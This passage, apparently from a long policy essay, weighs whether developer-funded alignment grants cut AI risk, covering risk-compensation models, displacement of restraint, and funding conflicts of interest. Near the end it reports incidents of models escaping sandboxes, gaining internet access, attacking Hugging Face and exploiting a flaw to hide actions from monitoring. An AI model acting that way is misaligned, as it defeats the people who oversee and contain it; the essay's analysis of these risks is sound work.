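Suppose the research makes skipping precautions less dangerous, reducing the chance of disaster from 1 − *s* to (1 − *s*)/*k*. If one of two teams reduces its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*, which is worth *ε* times the winner's chance of success. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its chance of success falls by *ε*/*k*. The two effects balance when the winner's chance of success is 1/(2*k*), unless the teams drop all their precautions before reaching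 that point.

| Danger of a given level of precautions | Precautions the teams take | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original model | 0.5 | 50% |
| Cut by a third (*k* = 1.5) | 0 | 67% |
| Halved (*k* = 2) | 0 | 50% |
| Cut by three quarters (*k* = 4) | 0 | 25% |

The first improvements make disaster more likely, and research helps on balance only once *k* is above 2. These figures assume the harshest possible rivalry, in which losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster. Still, they suggest that it is useful to ask of any grant whether the method makes careful work faster or careless work safer. Cheaper testing mostly makes careful work faster. A better way to contain the damage from a misbehaving model may make careless work much safer.

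In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a similar pattern in a race between two states. Safety investment can raise total risk at first, but beyond a certain level of safety, every further improvement lowers it. They found that this level is lower when the states are more hostile, because hostile states need less reassurance before they use the most powerful version of a technology.

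### Safety research and the decision to race

These models are mostly about how much risk a developer accepts. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when firms will slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, measured as a share of full speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

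If the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace and racing is an equilibrium. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain a safe pace, and racing regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium. Between those values, the firms may either keep a safe pace or race.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.6, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. *λ* lies between them, so the firms might race or hold back. If research lowers *λ*, the danger of going past the threshold, to 0.4, they can no longer sustain restraint. If research instead makes the threshold rise faster, at *g* = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and all-out racing stops being an equilibrium. Research therefore favours restraint when it raises the level of capability that is safe to build, but favours racing when it makes exceeding that level less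 deadly. Safety advances at a fixed rate in this model, so it can't show whether grants would speed up that progress.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), follows a similar logic. If the risk is low relative to the profits from scaling, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. If the risk is high, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. Firms that both fear the risk can therefore agree to stop, but a modest improvement in safety could make them willing to continue while the danger remains.

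Safety work still lowers the risk a good deal in some models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that accumulate safety knowledge as they race, so early lessons protect them at every later level of capability. The starting figures come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the labs use 5% of their computing power for safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every lab had to use 25%, the chance would fall to 53.6%.

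That is a large reduction, but it takes five times the computing power, which speeds up learning only about 1.6 times in Gan's model. Setting a common pace to suit the labs' joint interests would lower the chance to 4.1%. Gan presents the numbers as illustrations, not estimates of the real risk, but they show that safety research can be well worth having and still lower the risk much less than a slower pace would.

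### Evidence from people

All of this assumes that people adjust their behaviour when the danger changes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested that assumption in a game. Paired players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

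Players facing a 60% maximum and those facing 90% did not differ significantly in how reckless they were. Strong compensation would have made the 60% group more reckless. Players facing only 10% were somewhat more reckless, but the difference in later rounds wasn't statistically significant either. Opponents' behaviour mattered more, since players were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so. Players also tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance.

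This is some evidence against strong risk compensation and suggests that rivalry affects risk-taking more than the level of danger does. But the players risked only their own winnings, and none of them ran a company or had advisers to work out the odds.

Direct evidence about AI developers seems to be missing. It would have to show that a company accepted a more dangerous model because it had a better safety method, and outsiders rarely see how companies make these decisions. Even a clear sequence of events would be hard to interpret. If a company holds back a model, develops a safeguard and then releases the model, it may be taking more risk because of the safeguard, but it has also done what safety advocates ask for.

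Risk compensation by AI developers is a reasonable prediction, but nobody seems to have measured it yet, and there are hints in both directions. British ministers expect progress on alignment to encourage wider use of AI, which may be a good thing, just as a driver with better brakes may reasonably drive in the rain. But developers may not weigh safety against usefulness as neatly as the models assume. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes the loss of usefulness as an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, though other factors together may matter more. If habit or reputation determines how much risk a company takes, a better safety method may not change that at all.

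### Alignment work that makes AI more useful

Safety research can also speed up development without changing anyone's attitude to risk, because a system that does what people want is a better product. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers worked on the method partly to teach models goals that are hard to write down. The method also helped turn programs that only continued text into assistants that people would pay for.

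Guest and colleagues point out that RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, which probably brought OpenAI more money for later training runs. RLHF can also make a model more useful without making it safer. OpenAI first used it to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to make it harmless. When an outside tester of the earlier version posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

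Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended the research in a 2023 essay. He saw the method as a building block for more ambitious ones, not a complete solution. He also thought it had done little to speed up the industry, because developers could have made their models nearly as useful in other ways, such as training them on examples of good answers. He argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden jump.

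The point about substitutes is reasonable, but a defender of P4 has to apply it to a method's benefits as well as its side effects. If developers would soon have invented RLHF or something like it anyway, the researchers who invented it did little to speed up AI and also little to make it safer.

Guest and colleagues call the general difficulty the *relative progress problem*. Safeguards should improve faster than dangerous capabilities, but some alignment work may do more for the capabilities. They describe four ways this can happen:

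- More useful AI earns money for the next model, attracts other investors and helps engineers with their research.
- Alignment research can produce ideas for building stronger models. One team that found a way for models to handle longer texts said it couldn't have done so without inspiration from interpretability research.
- Researchers who want to improve capabilities can present their work as alignment to get funding, especially from programmes with broad or vague aims.
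- Warnings about very powerful AI can make people want to build it. Worries about AI risk played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

They suspect that the second and fourth effects are small, since many people are already trying to build stronger models and AI already gets plenty of attention. When a developer funds the research through grants, the money from more useful products seems the most serious of the four effects, because the developer can also sell the result.

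They advise favouring research that reduces large risks a lot compared with how much more useful it makes AI. Such grants are also more likely to support work that wouldn't otherwise happen, because companies already have good reasons to pay for usefulness. Much of The Alignment Project's theoretical work probably fits this description. For example, an economist's study of incentives is unlikely to bring AI companies much revenue in the next year.

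Guest and colleagues also suggest sharing some results only with people who work on safeguards, but they admit secrecy makes research harder to check and build on. It could also keep a good method from the rival that most needs it. Overall, they expect funders can manage these problems well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial.

### Careful and careless developers

Another argument, made on online forums about AI safety, is that only some developers will use the new methods. When research shows that models need more safeguards, careful labs adopt them and lose time to tests and repairs that careless labs skip. Labs with better models attract more investment and get more help from their own AI, so a small lead grows. Unless the law requires every lab to adopt the safeguards, the research ends up putting the labs most likely to cause a disaster in the lead.

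Suppose two labs start at the same point and the safeguards slow the careful one by 10%. After two years it would be 2.4 months behind, without counting any reaction from investors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this step some support, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

But the argument depends on careful labs falling behind, and so far that hasn't clearly happened. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, and investors still came to value it above OpenAI. Customers may pay more for a system they can trust. Research can also speed up a careful lab, for example by letting it finish in one month the tests it would otherwise have spent three months on. Laws that bind everyone are easier to pass if researchers can show lawmakers what goes wrong without them, so the argument is a better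 case for spending more on policy than for spending less on research.

Paying careful labs to make up for lost time does not reliably improve safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that subsidies for safety-conscious developers can fail to promote safety if their competitors are nearly as safety-conscious.

The forum argument also seems to conflict with the model by Trager and his co-authors, in which better methods help careless developers most. Both could be right, since a careless developer gains a lot from a safety method only if it uses it. Inoculation prompting requires little more than adding an instruction to the training examples, so even a developer that cares mainly about speed has little reason to refuse it. A method that adds three months of testing is much more likely to slow down only the developers that were already careful.

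## Whether funding research weakens the case for restraining capabilities

Grants for alignment research could do harm even if they don't lead any developer to take bigger risks. People who hear that experts are working on the problem may see less need to slow development, and a law or international agreement to restrain it could then fail for lack of support. A defender of P4 also has to subtract this *displacement* of restraint from the benefits of the research.

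An example shows how much displacement it would take to cancel the benefit of the grants. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 6% if development goes on at full speed and 2% under a binding slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown. The overall risk is then 4.8% (0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 6%). Grants lower the 6% but may also make a slowdown less likely:

| Risk at full speed, with the grants | Chance of a slowdown at which the benefit disappears | Fall from 30% |
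|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7% | 23.3 points |
| 5.5% | 20% | 10 points |
| 5.9% | 28.2% | 1.8 points |

The more effective research is, the more political damage it can do and still be worth having, so research that achieves little must do almost none. The example slightly understates the value of research, because it assumes that the methods help only if AI progress continues at full speed. A slowdown would give people more time to develop and use them.

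### Carlsmith's three security factors

Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* divides the ability to handle advanced AI into three "security factors":

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop each new level of capability safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given kind of development is.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

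Alignment grants mostly fund safety progress. Some broader safety grants fund risk evaluation, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers' programmes seem to fund little or no work on restraint.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, discussed restraint in a long 2026 essay. He starts from the premise that safety progress takes time. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe, they will fail, even if AI systems do most of the research. He thinks people who accept that this could happen but still reject restraint are in effect saying that in such a case "our plan is to die".

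A company can restrain itself in two ways. It can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and let others pass. Carlsmith notes that a company that drops out can still do safety research for everyone's benefit, and could probably spend more of its resources on it. Neither option does much to restrain other companies, so he also considers laws and treaties. He is fairly hopeful about national laws that would require a company to prove to a neutral body that its next step is safe, much as builders of nuclear plants and airliners must.

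International restraint is harder because governments can look for large data centres but can't easily see whether a rival is improving its algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would need about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to catch up. He still thinks many countries acting together could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling chips.

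His biggest worry is that restraint could concentrate power, for example if one country used military dominance to enforce it. Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this second danger is smaller than many people think. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' lead. Chinese companies would have less to copy if American ones slowed down. Limits on American computing power would still reduce the American advantage.

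Delay also means more deaths if safe, very capable AI would cure diseases and prevent other disasters. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes. Even if safe superintelligence ended both dangers, a year's delay would only need to cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He expects the first few years of a delay to easily meet that threshold.

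On this reasoning, good research can strengthen the case for restraint. A year's delay is probably worthwhile if a year of research cuts the risk by one percentage point, but it does not meet even the lower threshold if the research cuts the risk by only 0.05 points. This argument holds only while there is substantial risk left to remove, but nobody can yet show that the risk is close to zero. Carlsmith rejects the view that safety advocates should give up technical work and campaign only for restraint.

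He also gives a reason for developers to be careful about how they describe their grants. In some versions of the race, each side would rather go slowly if the other does, so its choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. A developer that treats continued scaling as inevitable and offers research as the only remedy may lead others to expect scaling, and so help make it inevitable.

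### Public attention and the charge of safetywashing

Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains, but the word is also a political accusation. The online essay *Beware safety-washing* uses it to mean misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company treats safety as a high priority. A company might choose whichever kind of safety suits it, or publicise its safety team without giving it much power. The essay compares this to hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry.

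People may feel safer than they are and prepare less. A company that gets credit for looking safe also has less reason to do the expensive work of being safe. These harms are plausible, but the essay argues for them by analogy. The closest it comes to a measurement is a food marketing firm's survey, in which claims about animal welfare and "natural" products made over half of consumers more willing to buy meat, dairy and eggs. Shoppers' responses to such claims are weak evidence of how voters would respond to a research grant.

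OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project doesn't fit the definition well, because OpenAI stated the sum and its purpose, and a public body chose the researchers. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of its $25 billion pledge is accurate but easier to misread, because someone who sees "AI resilience" in a headline may wrongly assume that most of the money will go towards controlling dangerous AI.

The grant is also probably too obscure to have changed many voters' minds. A $7.5 million contribution to a British research fund competed for attention with news of AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. Larger pledges might reassure more people, but for now the claim that research grants reduce public support for restraint is a conjecture.

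### The careers of safety-minded people

Few people know enough to work on either alignment or restraint, so a grant that draws one of them into alignment research could leave restraint with one fewer experienced advocate. Grace reported in 2022 that, in her experience, people who worried about AI tended to answer "of course not" to the idea of slowing it down and then avoid the subject, which is some evidence that restraint was neglected. But this was her impression of one community, and it predates most of the grants discussed here. People may have dismissed a slowdown because it seemed impossible, or because they had friends at the companies, rather than because anyone paid them to do something else.

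Critics on AI safety forums have focused on jobs inside the companies, objecting that careers advisers have listed roles at OpenAI and Anthropic as safety work when some were in engineering support or policy. They also argue more broadly that a company can use its alignment work to appear safe while it keeps scaling, which helps it avoid stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers. On this view, safety researchers who can't hope to keep up with scaling have a largely ceremonial job.

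Others reply that people inside the company can influence their colleagues, report reckless behaviour and be ready if the company's politics change. Both arguments are plausible, but the critics' case is weaker against outside grants, because a researcher with a university post doesn't depend on a developer for a salary and is freer to call for restraint. Many grantees also come from other fields, such as economics, and without a grant few would have spent the time drafting a treaty.

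The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, started out in technical alignment research but began shifting its focus to policy and communications in mid-2023. Barnett and Scher (2025) make the case for this shift in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think AI companies are on course to build systems that far surpass people, with little understanding of how these systems work and no reliable way to control them. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They expect this to lead to a worldwide halt, which could last decades.

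Barnett and Scher rated the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and high under either a US government race or light regulation of private companies. These ratings are their own judgments, and someone more hopeful about alignment would give different ones. They also admit that a halt would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy.

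MIRI argues that alignment research won't be ready in time unless development stops, and the halt it proposes would end only when researchers could justify confidence in continuing. It doesn't claim that grants have stopped anyone from supporting a halt. Someone persuaded by MIRI could therefore welcome every grant to The Alignment Project and still think that the companies paying for them should stop scaling.

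### Political cover and political spending

A developer could tell lawmakers that it already pays independent experts to work on alignment, so no new law is needed. A voluntary agreement would support this argument better than a grant because it looks more like regulation. In September 2026 six technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump and promised to work with independent auditors.

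Brockman and his wife, Anna, have also given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group is spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI said the couple gave the money in a personal capacity. They reportedly backed out of a pledge of another $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns part of OpenAI, gave the group a combined $50 million.

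The Brockmans' donation is more than three times OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project, and it is fair to ask which will affect the pace of AI more. But the donation doesn't show that OpenAI uses the grant as political cover. In the statements Reuters quotes, Leading the Future and its allies talk about a national framework for regulation, not alignment grants. The donors could have paid for the same campaign without the grant.

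Developers also fund the other side. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes *pre-emption*, the use of federal law to stop states from making their own AI rules. That is slightly more than The Alignment Project raised from all its funders. Another political group, Guardrails Alliance, formed to counter Leading the Future. Its representative Charlie Blaettler accused some industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" because they know what the public wants.

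Neither side's spending is a simple measure of support for restraint. Leading the Future says it wants strong national rules, and Brockman wrote in 2025 that supporting AI doesn't mean opposing regulation. A state law that Public First Action defends might protect consumers without affecting how fast companies train models. Still, a group that opposes delay as such threatens capability restraint more directly than any research grant does.

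### Whether companies feel they have done their duty

Finally, funding research might make a company's own leaders less cautious. Psychologists use the term *moral licensing* for people's tendency to feel freer to do something bad after doing something good. A board that has just approved a large grant might ask fewer questions about the next training run. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, since it would happen in private meetings and perhaps without anyone noticing.

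Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic could make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without the company. He expected its methods and good practices to spread to rivals in a "Race to the Top". A company that believes this could easily come to see its growth as a contribution to safety. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that Amodei didn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build it safely.

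However, this belief rests on Anthropic's work as a whole, not specifically on its grants to outsiders. Amodei also came to think that safety spending was not enough. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always put a substantial part of its effort into AI risks, but that recent events called for "not just investing in risk prevention" but also a slower pace.

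Defenders of grants answer all these worries by arguing that developers race to make money and avoid losing to their rivals, and wouldn't stop if the grants disappeared. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column, lists several motives that have nothing to do with alignment research. The first company to build a self-improving model might pull far ahead, the leaders don't trust one another with such power, and they fear China. They have also spent so much on computing power that they need more revenue soon.

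This reply is convincing about the companies but less so about lawmakers and the public. OpenAI earns the amount of its grant within hours, so the grant is unlikely to decide whether it trains another model. Lawmakers and the public don't share the companies' motives, and research could reassure them even if it doesn't reassure the companies. If competition keeps companies from stopping on their own, restraint has to come largely from governments, so reassuring governments could do more harm than reassuring the companies.

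### What led to calls for restraint in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people at companies that fund outside research asked for restraint, which they would be unlikely to do if grants strongly displaced it. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. All three companies pay for outside safety research.

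The letter's signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, so that people would have the option later. They didn't call for an immediate slowdown, though the letter's title might suggest that they did. Their reason was the prospect of such automation, and they said that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Commenting on the letter, the computer scientist Dawn Song pointed to her group's evaluations, which found that AI agents can discover and exploit flaws in real software. Research on what AI can do, rather than on how to align it, therefore helped to make the letter's case.

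OpenAI's pauses had more immediate causes. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in. OpenAI paused again in September after another model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

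Research helped OpenAI decide what to repair. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the outside groups METR and Redwood Research had found more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. This was mostly security work, and an alignment grant to a university would have contributed little to it.

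In his September essay, Amodei used both measurement and an incident to argue for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which METR had investigated. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

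He also said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he thought researchers couldn't have learned much from the extra time. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, useful alignment research is a reason to slow down. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what he wants companies to do with the time, including work on alignment and interpretability, better testing, and repairing weaknesses in their own operations.

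On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said neither a security incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused the delay, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and began waiting 14 days before using each newly trained model for capabilities research on the next one. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

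Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold, but an anonymous repost is weak evidence for such an important claim. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether. He considers a pause infeasible and also undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

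Outside pressure may have contributed to the delay. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and that campaigners were calling for a protest at the company the same day. A company in that position has good reason to look careful. But delaying its next product is an expensive way to do so, and there is no direct evidence that investors or protesters caused the delay.

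These steps are small compared with the pace of development. If capability doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. By mid-November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released new models. Zvi reports that outside evaluators working inside the companies have received less than the "employee-like" access they were promised. Someone who suspects safetywashing could see the delays as a new and more impressive form of it. Amodei's request for laws that would bind Anthropic too is evidence against that reading, although a law that only large companies can afford to obey might also protect them from competitors.

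The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of displacement, in which a company that pays for research loses interest in restraint. They can't rule out a weaker version, because nobody knows whether the calls for restraint would have been stronger without the grants. Comparing companies doesn't help much either, because there are only a few frontier developers and OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own security.

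People who want restraint also need research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a stated level of capability is developed within a jurisdiction. A government can't do that unless it can measure capability and find out who is training what. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how much better its models had become at predicting text, and proposed using this as a measure for pacing. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open questions, such as how governments could monitor known computing centres for violations of a halt. A developer worried that its alignment grants might weaken restraint could pay outsiders to answer some of these questions.

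## Conflicts of interest when developers fund alignment research

Suppose OpenAI paid a university group to study how governments could enforce a halt to AI development. If the group found a cheap, reliable method, OpenAI might regret funding the work. The researchers would know this when they chose their questions and wrote up their results, and their readers would know it too.

These researchers would have a *conflict of interest*, which the US Institute of Medicine defined in 2009 as a situation in which something secondary, such as income, might distort a professional's judgment about her main task. The conflict exists even if her judgment is sound, so asking a judge to step aside because her brother owns the company on trial doesn't accuse her of anything.

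Conflicts of interest matter to the argument for continued development because most people cannot check P2, P3 or P4 themselves. They rely on experts to tell them whether safety methods work and how dangerous the next model is. If most of those experts depend on developers, the public could be badly wrong about the risk without anyone lying.

### How a developer can influence research it doesn't run

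A company can change a field just by choosing which researchers to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest researchers whose views already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. Suppose 100 alignment researchers apply for grants. Sixty are optimists who expect to solve the problem while scaling continues, and 40 are pessimists who think solving it will require a long halt to scaling. If the company funds half of the optimists and a quarter of the pessimists, it funds 30 optimists and 10 pessimists. Optimists then make up 75% of funded researchers, compared with 60% of applicants, though nobody has changed their mind. Funded researchers also publish more and win more promotions, so the imbalance can grow.

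A company can also fund sound research that draws attention away from the harms of its own product. Coca-Cola has paid for a lot of research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Inactivity is a real cause, but also a convenient one for a soft drinks company. An AI company could similarly fund good studies of how criminals misuse its models while neglecting research on what the models might do on their own.

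Researchers who need a company's data have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that most social media companies gave researchers extensive access in the mid-2010s and that several have since cut it back. Alignment researchers who want to study an unreleased model are in an even weaker position.

Access often comes with limits on what researchers may publish. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the public write-up, as METR (2026) disclosed in its first lines.

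The hope of a job at a developer can influence researchers who have never had a grant from one. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry. A doctoral student who wants to work at Anthropic has a reason to be tactful about the company. Because frontier developers pay much more than universities, the hope of a job may influence more people than the hope of a second grant does. Former employees who still own shares have a more direct stake, since they get richer if the company grows.

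### What sponsorship does in other fields

The best measurements come from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues covered 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored drug or device studies with independent ones. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). So if half of the independent studies of a product had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

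Poorly run studies didn't explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The gap may come from choices those checks miss, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Companies may also be good at picking products that work, so some of the gap may not be bias.

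Alice Fabbri and colleagues asked in 2018 whether sponsors also influence which questions researchers study. Of the 36 relevant papers they found, 19 compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tended to fund research on things a company could sell. Seven more used companies' internal documents to describe how firms had reshaped whole fields by funding topics that supported their legal and political positions. The review doesn't combine these findings into a single estimate, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it is.

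Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies already behave in much the same way, and give statistical tests as one example. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results with a *p*-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 10% of the time. When Meta and outside researchers studied Facebook's possible harms to the 2020 US election, they used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of comparisons. They estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. This result had a *p*-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so they didn't count it as significant, although it would have passed the test for benefits.

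Correcting for multiple comparisons is good practice, and a careful researcher with no ties to Meta might have done the same. The example shows how much room researchers have to make choices that suit the company. But the paper bases its argument on selected cases, so readers can't use it to estimate how common such choices are.

Gnewuch and Ruas used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to work out who had funded each one. The share with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

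Frequent citation could mean that company funding draws attention to the work, but it could also mean that companies fund strong research groups or that their computing power allows better experiments. Industry-funded papers also cited one another more than other papers cited them, but only by about 2%. The data end in 2022, before most of the relevant grants, and exclude NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database didn't cover it. The study shows that industry-funded work is cited often, but it doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

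### How much of this applies to alignment

Bias towards favourable results is probably a bigger problem for safety testing than for alignment theory. A drug company wants a trial to show that its drug works, and an AI company may want an evaluator to find that its model is safe. But OpenAI has no obvious reason to prefer one result over another when two economists study an agent that can forget, and anyone who doubts their proof can check it.

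Fabbri's finding about topics seems to apply more widely. A developer can fund excellent work on alignment and almost nothing on restraint, and reviewers who read the papers one at a time will not notice the gap.

Alignment research can be harder to check independently than medical research. Once a drug is on sale, a critic can buy it and run her own trial, but she can't buy a model that a developer uses only internally. It is also harder to guess which results would benefit an AI developer than which would benefit a drug company. A frightening test result may alarm regulators, but it can also make a model look powerful and attract investors.

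### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original maths problems so hard that the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Until then, the public and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

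The arrangement attracted wide attention in January 2025, after a user of the online forum LessWrong complained about it. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

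No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of them when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but Epoch offered innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used more computing power in its December test, and the two tests used different sets of problems. Trust in the result suffered mostly because of the secrecy, since people who learned about the contract after the score was published had no good way to tell whether the result was fair.

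Epoch has since named OpenAI as the funder. It has also withheld the solutions to about 50 of the problems to check whether a model does worse on those. It did the same for 20 of the 50 problems in a harder set it added later in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page also lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 for general support. Funding like this makes it easier for Epoch to turn down a contract with a secrecy clause. But a commission isn't a donation, so the page wouldn't necessarily reveal another deal like the one for FrontierMath.

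OpenAI was paying for a test of capability, while alignment grants usually fund a different kind of work. The example is still a useful warning for alignment research, because OpenAI didn't have to change any problems for people to doubt the result. It also slightly supports the case for developer funding, since hundreds of new problems from professional mathematicians are expensive, and without OpenAI the benchmark might have been smaller or come later.

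### Philanthropy that depends on developers' shares

Researchers can depend on a developer's success without taking any of its money. Philanthropists pay for much of the outside work on AI safety, and a growing number of them are rich because they own shares in AI companies.

In September, Alexander Berger said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that organisations like Redwood Research clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. OpenAI later brought in Redwood and other groups to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

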